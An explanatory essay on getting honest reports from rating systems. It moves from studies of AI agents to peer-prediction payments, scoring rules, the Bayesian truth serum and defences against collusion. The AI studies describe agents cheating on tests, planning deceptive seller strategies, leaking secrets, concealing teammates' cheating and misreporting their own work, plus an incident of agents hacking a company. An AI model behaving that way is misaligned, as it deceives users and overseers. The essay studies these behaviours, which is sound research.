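If Maya recommends Coco as authentic, her report is a lie. If she says only that Alex will enjoy it, she has given bad advice for money but may not have said anything false. Alex ends up in the wrong restaurant either way, but a site that checks reports for false statements would catch only the lie.

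The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so Pham's rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

### Gaming the ratings in a simulated market

A seller can also profit from a reputation system in which every rating is true. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a shop in which GPT-4o ran the sellers and the buyers. Sellers chose each product's actual quality and advertised quality. Buyers learned the actual quality only after paying, then gave a thumbs up if the product was as good as advertised and a thumbs down if it wasn't. Ratings became visible only after a delay.

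Sellers couldn't buy ratings or write their own, so the simulation doesn't test whether agents would form rings or sell praise. Lei and colleagues did question the sellers, before they acted, about any plans to exploit known weaknesses in rating systems. All planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would arrive too late to matter. About 63 percent planned to come back under a new identity, and about 43 percent planned to exploit the early rounds, when buyers had no ratings to read. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, but Lei and colleagues also saw sellers return strategically under new identities and sell falsely advertised goods.

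The misreport here is a seller's false advertisement of its own goods. The seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from a low-quality product advertised as high quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. The deposit was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to have the claim checked and received the deposit if it was false. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale instead of gaining $6, so lying under a warrant earned less on average than honestly selling high quality when the chance of a challenge was above 25 percent.

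With warrants, falsely advertised sales fell from about 46 of 357 (13 percent) to 14 of 462 (3 percent). Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. But these levels depend heavily on the set-up. When sellers could message one another, false sales stayed below ten on average without warrants, even though the messages also described financial pressure. When that pressure was a price war, warrants made little difference, with 8.0 false sales against 9.8.

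A deposit like this works only because somebody can settle the question by inspecting the product, and there is no product to inspect when a buyer complains that a consultant was rude.

### A teammate who admits cheating

Reporters sometimes know about misconduct that nobody has asked them to report. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) studied this situation and related questions with 420 teams of coding agents. They used seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that followed a script.

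No task could be passed honestly. An agent might have to write a function that identifies leap years, for example, and pass five tests, one of which wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. It could pass all five only by changing the faulty test or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for 1900. To add pressure, the instructions said that the agent had already failed three times.

In a third of the teams, the scripted agent then posted a message in the team chat that said it had cheated on its own faulty test and that "everyone does it with these broken suites." Each of the other agents finished by writing a report to the user, in which it could mention the confession. Each model had 60 agents in these teams.

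The two Claude models mentioned the teammate's cheating in roughly 87 to 97 percent of their reports, while the other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Ozer and colleagues gave all seven the same instructions and confession, so the difference must come from the models, presumably from how their developers trained them.

An agent that left out the confession hadn't lied. Nobody had asked about the teammate, and the instructions told each agent to work alone and not to discuss its task with the others. But a user who read five models' reports usually wouldn't have learned that a member of the team had cheated.

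The confession also made agents that cheated themselves more likely to describe cheating as normal. After reading it, 13.7 percent of them did so, compared with 3.4 percent when the scripted agent had said nothing. They often presented cheating as the team's custom, though one teammate's remark is poor evidence of that.

### When agents do raise the alarm

In a study by Google DeepMind, a good number of agents objected to cheating without being asked. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The instructions forbade cheating, but one agent found that it could make a problem trivial by redefining the symbols. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents could copy the trick, and some agents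 also spread it by private message.

Other agents checked the suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues and filed complaints. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas*, a news report in Spanish, gives a final count of 24 whistleblowers and 14 cheats. When their warnings had little effect, some whistleblowers used a form meant for reporting software faults to alert the people running the experiment.

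Agents behaved very differently in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' records. Cadena 3 quotes George Ingebretsen as saying that only about five or six of what he called thousands of agents considered reporting the incident, and that none did.

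What a reporting agent stood to gain or lose may explain part of the contrast. The DeepMind agents competed for problems, so each false proof could take a problem away from an honest agent, which then had something to gain by exposing the cheat. An agent that had joined the attack on Hugging Face would have been reporting itself as well. The DeepMind agents also had a public board, a feedback form and an explicit rule against cheating that they could appeal to. These are guesses from two cases, which differed in the models and in almost everything else.

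Two hotlines for AI agents have since opened, one built by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Many agents can read web pages but can't send messages, so his hotline lets them write their report into the URL they request. This makes reporting easier for an agent that wants to do it, but doesn't help much with the agents in Ozer and colleagues' teams, which could already report the cheating in a sentence and mostly didn't. A hotline also has to deal with false accusations, which are as easy to send as true ones.

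### Silence and direct questions

Agents that keep quiet may still answer truthfully when asked. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service and keep a secret access token safe. Other agents on a forum offered the solution in exchange for the token, and the coding agents had to run an untrusted script to enter the forum.

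Of the 43 agents that gave away the token, only 8 told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. In the 117 cases where an agent ran the script, the agent volunteered this 15 times and admitted it 109 times when asked. In the other eight cases, about 7 percent, the agent did not admit it even when asked directly.

The agents were reporting on their own conduct and, at least within the test, had nothing to lose by admitting the leaks. They might be less forthcoming about a partner they needed, or if an admission led to their replacement. Still, asking takes little effort, and it would have told a user about all of these leaks, including the more than four out of five that the agents did not volunteer.

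The same precaution should help with reports on others if agents are more willing to leave things out than to lie, as AE Studio's figures suggest. If a form includes the question "Did any other agent break a rule?", an agent that would otherwise have left out a violation has to answer falsely to hide it. Ozer and colleagues' agents wrote their reports without such a question, so their results don't show whether it would work for teammates.

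### Lie, bias or mistake?

A misreport has to be deliberate, and it is hard to establish what a person intended. With a model, researchers can sometimes look for evidence of intent in the reasoning it wrote before it acted.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared agents' reasoning with their reports to users after the agents had cheated on impossible coding tasks, such as a leap-year function. In 454 of 467 cases (97 percent), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the instructions. In about a third of cases it called its own method a hack or cheating, and in about a third it considered whether a reviewer would notice. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model. When an agent recognises in its reasoning that its code breaks the specification, but states or implies in its report that the code follows it, ignorance is hardly a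 plausible excuse.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out considerations that affected the answer. An agent that never mentions a conflict may still have detected it. Gemini's praise for the agent that had refused to donate could be a lie, a misreading of the instructions or a habit of being pleasant, and we can't tell which from the message alone.

An independent replication in 2026 found that models graded some peers too kindly when a low grade had consequences for the peer, and that they did much the same for humans. This resembles how the Airbnb guests gave good ratings to hosts they liked, although the result doesn't establish that the models had similar reasons.

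A biased rating can still be honest. A model used as a judge may prefer text that resembles its own, perhaps because familiar phrasing looks clearer to it. If it gives such an essay 8 out of 10 and an equally good essay in another style 7, the one-point difference is an error, but the model may be accurately reporting its own assessment.

Researchers can separate bias from deceit by changing the grade's consequences. Suppose the judge grades the same two essays twice, once when the grades have no consequences and once when an author graded below 7.5 loses future work. If the gap between the essays is one point both times, the judge is probably biased. If both essays get 7 in the first round and one rises to 8 in the second, the judge is adjusting its grades to their consequences.

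The two problems also need different remedies. Paying for honesty can change what a liar reports, but a biased judge already reports its own assessment, so payment would not change its grade. As with gossip, more judges help only if their errors are independent. Suppose 25 judges all overrate an essay by one point, and each also makes random errors of about two points. Averaging their grades reduces the random error to about 0.4 points, but the one-point bias remains. Judges that all run on the same model may well share such a bias.

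## How can a payment reward honesty when no one can check the report?

The deposits in Lei and colleagues' simulated market kept sellers honest because an inspection could settle who was right. Often no inspection is possible, for several reasons that Miller and colleagues give. A question of taste, such as whether a meal was good, has no correct answer to look up. Only the owner of a dishwasher knows how often it breaks down. Other facts come out years later, too late to influence the person reporting. And an admissions officer who can veto an applicant can make the outcome agree with a bad report.

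A site can pay for reports it can't check, as Airbnb did with coupons, but a flat payment gives people no reason to be honest. To reward honesty, the site needs something to compare each report with, and usually it has only other buyers' reports on the same seller.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme is to pay a buyer when her report matches another buyer's. Suppose good sellers satisfy 80 percent of their buyers and bad sellers satisfy 30 percent. Based on one seller's record, everybody is 90 percent sure it is good. A buyer orders a lamp from this seller, and it arrives broken.

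By Bayes' rule, her estimate of the chance that the seller is good falls from 90 to 72 percent. She therefore puts the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied at 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the site pays $1 for a match, an honest complaint earns her 34 cents on average and false praise earns 66 cents.

Paying for agreement therefore discourages the reports that readers most need. Each withheld complaint also makes the seller's record look better, so the next unhappy buyer has even more reason to keep quiet.

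With these satisfaction rates, the scheme rewards honesty as long as buyers start out between 20 and 70 percent sure that the seller is good. Above 70 percent, dissatisfied buyers gain by hiding their experience, and below 20 percent, satisfied buyers do.

### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues base their solution on an older problem, how to pay a forecaster. Suppose a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70 percent and must announce a probability q. If we pay her q when it rains and 1 − q when it stays dry, an honest forecast earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. She would earn 0.70 on average by announcing that rain is certain, so this payment encourages her to exaggerate.

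A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states her true belief. One example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, write it in a form that pays

2q − q² − (1 − q)² if it rains, and

2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it doesn't.

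The subtracted terms act as a charge for boldness. They come to 0.5 for a forecast of 50 percent and to 1 for a claim of certainty. If the forecaster's true belief is p, her expected payment works out as

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms don't depend on what she announces. The last term is zero if she announces p, and any other forecast lowers her expected payment by twice the square of its distance from p, so the rule is proper. In the rain example, an honest forecast earns an expected 0.58, and a claim of certainty earns 0.58 − 2 × 0.3² = 0.40.

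### From a report to a forecast

Buyers don't want to announce probabilities, so in the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, a buyer reports only whether she was satisfied. The site uses her answer to calculate a probability forecast of another buyer's report, called the reference report, and pays her as if she had made that forecast herself.

In this example, everyone thinks a new seller is good with probability 0.5, and the satisfaction rates are the same as before. A satisfied buyer raises that probability to 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727 and expects another buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.664. A dissatisfied buyer lowers it to 0.1 / 0.45 = 0.222 and expects another buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.411. The site puts these two forecasts into the quadratic rule and gets four possible payments.

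| Buyer's report | Forecast that the reference report is "satisfied" | Payment if it is "satisfied" | Payment if it is "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.119 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.411 | 0.306 | 0.662 |

If the other buyer is honest, a satisfied buyer earns 0.664 × 0.774 + 0.336 × 0.119 = 0.554 on average by telling the truth, and 0.426 by lying. A dissatisfied buyer earns 0.516 by telling the truth and 0.388 by lying. A lie costs 0.128 either way, which is twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts.

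The method also works for the buyer with the broken lamp, whose seller everyone had thought 90 percent likely to be good. She can complain and still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, because her complaint only lowers the site's forecast of satisfaction to 0.66, which is what she believes. Praise would set the forecast at 0.78, which she thinks is too high.

Miller and colleagues give a similar example using another proper rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. In their example, a dissatisfied customer still believes there is a 0.54 probability that the next customer will be satisfied, so paying for agreement would reward lying. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report earns −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Both numbers are negative because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, but the site can add the same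 amount to every payment without changing which report is best.

The choice of scoring rule matters less than one might expect, and Miller and colleagues find no rule that is clearly best overall. The logarithmic rule is the simplest, and its payments vary less for a given amount of effort, at least when the information follows a normal distribution. But its penalties become enormous when something very unlikely happens. With more than two grades, the quadratic rule can pay more for a forecast that gave a lower probability to what happened.

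Buyers don't need to do this arithmetic, but they must trust the site to do it correctly. That trust may be hard to keep, because an honest report sometimes earns less than a lie would have. A dissatisfied buyer who tells the truth earns 0.306 if the reference report is "satisfied", but would have earned 0.774 by lying. Miller and colleagues worry that people will blame such results on their honesty rather than on chance, and they suggest that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system.

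### What the proof assumes

Without payments, honesty is an equilibrium only because every report earns the same amount. Under peer prediction, a buyer does strictly better by telling the truth if four assumptions hold: the site and the buyers start with the same beliefs about the seller and the satisfaction rates, one buyer's experience carries information about another's, buyers care only about the average payment, and the other buyers are honest.

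The payments reward honesty only if other buyers are honest too, because the site can't check what actually happened. If all other buyers report "satisfied" whatever happens, a buyer earns 0.774 by doing the same and 0.306 by complaining. Always reporting "satisfied" is therefore also an equilibrium, but an uninformative one, since the reports don't depend on what anyone observed. It pays more than the 0.537 that honest buyers earn on average, and groups of buyers may well settle on it. The next section takes up this problem.

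Honest reporting remains a buyer's best choice even if a few of her peers are dishonest. In the seller example, a buyer does best to report "satisfied" if she thinks the chance of a satisfied reference report is above 0.537, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A dissatisfied buyer therefore still does best to report honestly if fewer than about 21 percent of buyers always report "satisfied" and the rest are honest.

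When buyers report one after another, the site can update its beliefs after each report and score each buyer against the next, but it has nobody to score the last buyer against. The payment then gives the last buyer no reason to be honest, so the buyer before has none either, and so on back to the first, as happened with cooperation in the donation game with a known last round. Miller and colleagues avoid the problem by holding back the last three reports and scoring them against one another in a circle.

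The second assumption fails completely if good and bad sellers satisfy the same share of buyers. A buyer's experience then doesn't help predict the next buyer's, so both reports lead to the same forecast and a lie costs nothing. More often, it helps only a little. If everyone is already 99 percent sure that a seller is good, one bad lamp hardly changes the forecast. The two forecasts are 0.798 and 0.783, and a lie costs less than 0.0005. To deter the same lie, the site would have to pay almost 280 times as much as it would for the new seller. Peer prediction therefore becomes more expensive as a seller becomes better known.

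One buyer's experience can also be a poor guide to another's if the seller chooses whom to cheat, for example by treating regular customers well and cheating strangers. Miller and colleagues designed the method for products, whose quality stays fixed, and warn that strategic sellers could disrupt it. This seriously limits its use in reputation systems, which are meant to discipline sellers who can choose how to behave.

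Buyers may also dislike risk, and then they don't just maximise their average payment. In the seller example, a buyer who values money by its square root, a common model of moderate caution, still does best by telling the truth, but the proof no longer guarantees this. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a score of 0.774 becomes a 77.4 percent chance of winning a fixed prize. A buyer who wants the best chance of winning should then try to maximise the average score, as the theory requires. The site can also score each buyer against several others and pay the average, which reduces the role of luck.

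Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, measure people's attitudes to risk and use them to correct the forecasts that a proper scoring rule produces. When they tried this on forecasts of how stocks would perform, the corrections made people's probabilities more consistent with one another, but not fully consistent.

### Paying buyers to look

A buyer can file a report without opening the parcel. On Slashdot, a news site where readers earn points for rating comments, staff noticed that some ratings arrived faster than anyone could have read the comments.

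Under peer prediction, a buyer earns less by guessing than by looking. A buyer who hasn't looked expects another buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.55. She earns 0.479 on average if she reports "satisfied" and 0.466 if she reports "dissatisfied". If she opens the parcel, tests the lamp and tells the truth, her average rises to 0.537, a gain of 0.057 over her better guess. That gain is less than half of what a buyer loses by deliberately lying, because an uninformed guess is often right by luck.

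The site can give buyers more reason to look by multiplying all the payments by the same number, which doesn't affect the incentive to be honest. If the payments are in dollars and testing the lamp is 10 cents' worth of trouble for the buyer, the multiplier must be above 1.74. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists, as long as the other buyers look and report honestly. Under some further conditions, the site can also use the multiplier to choose how carefully buyers look, because each extra check improves the forecast by less than the last.

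Miller and colleagues show that three or more buyers can fund one another's payments. Suppose the site scores Ines against Omar, Omar against Ruth, and Ruth against Ines. Ines can then pay for Omar's score, which depends only on what Omar and Ruth report, so she can't reduce her bill by lying. The same applies to the other two. But each buyer then only breaks even on average, before counting the effort of looking, so an outsider has to add money to make them willing to join. Alternatively, the site could reward buyers with points or privileges, which it can create for free.

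### Outweighing a reason to lie

Buyers often care about more than the payment. They may want to help a friend who owns the shop, or fear a retaliatory rating. A large enough multiplier can outweigh these motives. If a buyer could gain $1 by lying, a multiplier above 7.84 makes the lie cost more than $1. The eBay buyer with the cracked lamp, who expected to lose 1.34 by complaining openly, would need a multiplier of about 10.5.

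The site has to guess the most that any buyer could gain by lying, and a higher guess means paying more for every report. Payments large enough to outweigh a friendship also increase the reward for testing lamps, so some buyers may spend more time testing than the information is worth.

With a multiplier of 7.84, an honest buyer receives $4.21 on average, a lot for one rating. Much of that money does nothing. If the reference report is "satisfied", the buyer receives at least 0.306 before scaling, whichever report she makes. If it is "dissatisfied", she receives at least 0.119. These amounts can't influence her choice, so the site can keep them. It then pays only for a match:

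- 0.467 × 7.84 = $3.66 if both reports are "satisfied"
- 0.543 × 7.84 = $4.26 if both are "dissatisfied"

The average payment falls to $2.47, and a lie still costs $1.

The remaining option is to pay buyers for agreement, but in unequal amounts. The original scheme failed because it paid the same for matching a common report as for matching a rare one. For the seller with the fine record, the site could pay a buyer $1 for matching another buyer's report of satisfaction and $2.50 for matching a report of dissatisfaction. The buyer with the broken lamp then earns an average of 85 cents by complaining and 66 cents by giving false praise. A satisfied buyer earns an average of 78 cents by telling the truth and 55 cents by lying.

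### The smallest sufficient payments

Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, generalize this trimming. They treat the payments as unknowns and compute the cheapest set that meets three requirements. An honest report must pay more than any false one, by at least what the buyer would gain from the lie. The average payment must make up for the trouble of reporting. No payment can be negative, since most sites can't fine their users. These requirements are all linear, so standard software can find the minimum by linear programming.

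In their example, a buyer has hired a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. Good plumbers do satisfactory work 90 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent. The job costs 1 and reporting costs the buyer 0.01. She could gain 0.06 by falsely complaining, perhaps because the plumber would then charge less and have more time for her. She could gain 0.02 by falsely praising the plumber, which would make rival plumbers look worse and perhaps make them cheaper to hire.

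The cheapest payments are 0.086 when two buyers agree that the work was good and 0.1 when they agree that it was bad. An honest buyer receives 0.07 on average, or 7 percent of the price. The three standard scoring rules, scaled and shifted to meet the same requirements, cost between 0.17 and 0.22. Jurca and Faltings found a similar two- to threefold gap in 2,000 randomly generated markets. An ordinary laptop of the time could calculate the payments in about half a second, even with 16 possible grades. The payments depend on the current beliefs about the plumber, so the site has to recalculate them as new reports come in. It can save work by publishing reports in batches.

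Using more reference reports further reduces the payments needed for honesty. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) show that the cheapest scheme for two possible grades pays a buyer only if all the other reports agree with hers. By their formula, a site that compares each report on our new seller with two others would pay $3.53 when all three buyers are satisfied and $4.49 when none is. The average payment falls from $2.47 to $1.74. The extra report helps because a buyer's own experience changes her expectation of a unanimous result more than her expectation of a single report. But paying for unanimity rewards any group that agrees in advance on what to say.

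### Beliefs that the site doesn't know

All these payments rely on the site knowing what buyers believed before they bought. Suppose the site puts the probability that the new seller is good at 0.5, but a buyer puts it at 0.9 because a friend told her the seller is excellent. Her lamp arrives broken, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.66, almost exactly the forecast the site attaches to praise. Under the original table of payments, she earns more on average from false praise (0.551) than from an honest complaint (0.427).

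Smaller disagreements do no harm if lying brings no outside gain, because those payments keep buyers honest whenever their private estimate is between about 0.25 and 0.76. Minimum payments don't have this margin, because the site has cut the reward for honesty until it is only just larger than the gain from lying.

*Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, gives an example in which the site puts the probability that the seller is good at 0.8 and any lie brings the buyer 0.05. If a buyer privately puts that probability at 0.82 and has a bad experience, she earns 0.082 by telling the truth and 0.087 by lying, so a difference of two percentage points is enough to make her lie.

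Miller and colleagues suggest that the site ask buyers what they had believed about the seller. If a buyer cares only about the payment, her best choice is then to be honest about both her belief and her experience. Jurca and Faltings show that this no longer holds when she has an outside gain from lying. The same buyer can claim that she had thought the seller good with probability only 0.11 and then report a good experience. Together, the false belief and the false report leave the site with the same estimate of the seller as her true belief and bad experience would have. She earns 0.176, including her outside gain, compared with 0.088 for complete honesty.

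Asking before the purchase prevents this, because a buyer doesn't yet know what she will want to hide. But every customer then has to fill in a form about probabilities before she can buy anything, and the site has to mediate each sale to enforce this.

Jurca and Faltings prefer payments that keep buyers honest over a range of private beliefs. In their example, covering every belief from 0.78 to 0.82 would raise the average payment by only about 5 percent, from 0.074 to 0.078. But if private beliefs ranged from 0.5 to 0.98, a dissatisfied buyer at the top of the range would be more optimistic about the next buyer than a satisfied buyer at the bottom. No payment that depends only on a buyer's own report and one reference report could then make both of them honest.

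A reporter may also know something about the other reporters. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who likes a proposal but can tell that the computer scientists won't. If the site asks only for her opinion and scores it by comparing it with a computer scientist's, she may move her report towards what she expects him to say. They suggest asking each reviewer to judge the proposal separately from each discipline's viewpoint, so that she can report both her own opinion and the one she expects from the computer scientists. The site would also need to allow for known differences in taste, such as those between fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies.

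### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for sites that don't know what people believed beforehand. It asks each person for an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate forecasts, and the rest rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a large number of buyers rate our new seller. Satisfied buyers predict that 66.4 percent of other buyers will be satisfied, and dissatisfied buyers predict 41.1 percent. If the seller is good, 80 percent of buyers are satisfied but the average prediction is about 61 percent, so "satisfied" is surprisingly common. If the seller is bad, 70 percent are dissatisfied but the average prediction of dissatisfaction is about 51 percent, so "dissatisfied" is surprisingly common.

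A buyer with a broken lamp thinks that the seller is bad with probability 0.78 and expects 59 percent of buyers to be dissatisfied. She knows that satisfied buyers expect only 34 percent, which pulls the group's prediction below hers. She therefore expects "dissatisfied" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicts. Prelec's formula takes the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by a type of average of its predicted shares. Under this formula, her answer earns about 0.12 on average if she is honest and about −0.29 if she gives false praise.

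The site can apply this formula without knowing the 0.5, the 80 percent or the 30 percent. But the buyers must share initial beliefs, so the friend's private tip would remain a problem. Kong and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only for an infinitely large group. They also find that no other equilibrium has a higher expected score for the answer than honesty, though some may pay just as much. Each person also has to make a forecast, which takes more work than clicking on a star.

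### Do people respond to these payments?

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports encouraging tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list. A third of the items were invented. The serum's scoring formula heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and participants whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. The researchers knew which items were invented, but the formula didn't use that knowledge. The tests measured whether people exaggerated their own knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would rate a seller they liked or feared.

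Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others on Mechanical Turk, a site that offers small online tasks for pay. Workers received a signal and had to report it. Those who got a flat fee told the truth more often than those who got peer-prediction payments. The experimenters knew the true probabilities, so mistaken beliefs on their part can't explain the result.

Kong and colleagues point out that reporting the signal took almost no effort, so workers paid a flat fee had little reason to shirk. The workers also saw only the payments. Nobody told them that honesty was a good strategy if the others were honest, though an actual site would. Miller and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honest forecasts earned the most under a proper scoring rule. But forecasts are scored against what actually happens in the weather or the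 market, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had to guess what other workers would do. Many people are honest without any payment, and a payment that depends on other people's reports may lead them to think about matching those reports instead of telling the truth.

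## What happens when reporters coordinate or are bribed?

Under the payments calculated for the new seller, buyers who all report "satisfied" without testing their lamps earn 0.774, while honest buyers earn an average of 0.537. Always reporting "dissatisfied" is also an equilibrium and pays 0.662.

Jurca and Faltings show that when buyers choose between two reports and the site compares each report with one other, any scoring rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a lying equilibrium that pays more. For honesty to be a best reply, matching the other report must pay more than contradicting it. The largest of the four possible payments, one for each combination of the two reports, is therefore for a match. Buyers who all give the report that earns this payment receive it every time, while honest buyers sometimes disagree and receive a mixture of all four.

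Kong and colleagues found that such a scheme has between seven and nine equilibria. The seller example has nine. In one of them, every buyer reports the opposite of her experience and earns 0.525 on average. In another, satisfied buyers tell the truth and dissatisfied buyers praise the seller 21 percent of the time. This pays 0.542, so buyers gain slightly from moderate dishonesty if they all lie at the same rate.

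### Rewarding near-agreement

Real products fail now and then, so honest reports rarely agree completely. Jurca and Faltings use this to deter collusion. They compare each report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of the others agree with it.

Suppose four buyers rate the new seller. The site pays $9 for "satisfied" if exactly two of the other three buyers say the same, and $8.50 for "dissatisfied" if exactly two of the others say that. Otherwise it pays nothing. When the others are honest, a buyer who lies loses at least $1 on average. Honest buyers earn an average of $3.03. Four buyers who always praise the seller now earn nothing. If all four report the opposite of their experience, they earn an average of $3.02, a cent less than when all four are honest.

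The four can still exploit these payments by taking different roles. If three always praise the seller and one always complains, each of the three agrees with exactly two others and earns $9, while the fourth earns nothing. Jurca and Faltings therefore add a tiny payment for complete agreement. The fourth buyer then earns more by praising the seller too, and once she does, nobody earns more than the tiny payment.

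This defence fails if the buyers can share their money. The three can split their $27 with the fourth, so each gets $6.75, more than twice what they would earn by reporting honestly. Sharing is hard among strangers who earn points on a website, but one person with four accounts receives all the payments and doesn't need to arrange a split.

Payments also fail if buyers compare experiences before they report. Suppose Ines already knows that two of the other three buyers will report "satisfied". The same report then pays her more whether or not her lamp works, so no payment can make honesty strictly better in both cases.

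The table gives the results of Jurca and Faltings for different kinds of collusion.

| Who colludes | What they can do | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree beforehand to follow one common rule | Honesty is the only common rule that is an equilibrium |
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on different roles | Lying equilibria remain, but none makes every member better off than honesty |
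| Everyone | Compare experiences before reporting | Nothing |
| Everyone | Share their earnings | Nothing |
| Up to half | Take different roles without sharing | Honesty is usually a colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do |
| All but one | Share their earnings, like one party's Sybils | Honesty earns the group most, but the payments can be very high |

The last two rows assume that everyone outside the group is honest, but the site doesn't need to know who they are. If colluders who don't share money make up more than half of the reporters, they can offset the honest reports, and no payment makes honesty the best choice in every case.

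Jurca and Faltings calculated the cost of these payments for 5,000 randomly generated markets with 5 to 25 reporters. Guarding against collusion by up to a third of the reporters added almost nothing to the cost when the colluders didn't share money, but the cost rose exponentially above a third. When a single party controlled many accounts, the steep rise began at about half of the reporters. A rating ring that posts many ratings on a new seller's page can easily exceed both limits.

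### A fine when everyone else agrees

Kong and colleagues leave the lying equilibria in place but make each of them pay less than honesty. They first choose payments so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except the two in which everybody always gives the same report. In the seller example, it is enough to pay $1 when two buyers agree on "satisfied", $1.50 when they agree on "dissatisfied", and nothing when they disagree. Honesty then pays 76.3 cents on average, and the best-paying lying equilibrium, leaving aside those two, pays 75.4 cents.

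Always reporting "dissatisfied" still pays $1.50, so the site also fines each buyer if all the *other* buyers give the same report as one another. Her own report has no effect on her fine, so the fine doesn't change which report is best for her. With 30 buyers and a $1 fine, buyers who always complain end up with 50 cents each, and buyers who always praise end up with nothing. Honest buyers still average 76 cents, because 29 honest buyers all agree less than once in a thousand times.

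The method needs many reporters. With ten honest buyers, the other nine all agree about 9 percent of the time, and the fines could eliminate the small advantage of reporting honestly. Kong and colleagues calculate that at most 30 reporters are needed in a harder case, where the seller is known only to satisfy between 50 and 90 percent of buyers. With only two reporters, no payment of this kind can make honesty pay best.

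*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market in which reporters revise a shared forecast one after another. Each earns money for improving the forecast, as judged by a later report. Repeating the same uninformative forecast is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer attractive, because nobody improves the forecast and everyone after the first reporter earns zero.

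### Paying across several sellers

All these methods look at one seller at a time. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a payment that uses buyers' reports on several sellers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe it along with many of its successors. The site takes two buyers and checks whether they agree about a seller they have both rated. It then subtracts a measure of how often their reports agree when they concern different sellers:

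score = agreement on the same seller − agreement on different sellers.

In the example, two honest buyers of the same lamp agree 63 percent of the time. If they rate different sellers, they agree 50.5 percent of the time because both reports are common. Honest buyers therefore earn 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average. Buyers who praise everyone always agree, whether they rate the same seller or different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Buyers who toss a coin also average 0.

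The site doesn't need to know what buyers believed beforehand, which removes one of the main difficulties with the original payments. But buyers must rate several sellers, and the sellers must look alike before anyone has dealt with them. Honest reporting also only ties for the highest payment, because buyers who report the opposite of every experience earn 0.125 too.

Exact agreement is a crude test when there are more than two grades, since four stars and five stars often mean nearly the same thing. The correlated agreement method, from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), counts two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Reporters then can't earn more through any joint strategy than by reporting honestly, and they earn less with any strategy that ignores what they observed.

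### Going by the seller's name

These guarantees assume that buyers can base their reports only on their experience, but buyers also see the seller's name. Suppose they all report "satisfied" for names starting with A to M and "dissatisfied" for names starting with N to Z, with half of the sellers in each group. Two buyers' reports then always match for the same seller and match half the time for different sellers, so each buyer earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times as much as an honest buyer, without having to inspect the goods.

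Students who grade one another's essays could coordinate by basing their grades on an essay's length or number of spelling mistakes, which they can see at a glance. Shnayder and Parkes included this possibility in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* when they simulated several payment methods on three million student assessments from the online course provider edX.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment based only on reports can rule out buyers reporting on names instead of lamps if it has to work without advance knowledge of how experiences are distributed. The site can't tell from the reports which of the two buyers are describing. A method that rewards agreement about lamps will also reward agreement about names, and may well reward it more. Even when both pay the same, buyers prefer names because reading one takes no effort.

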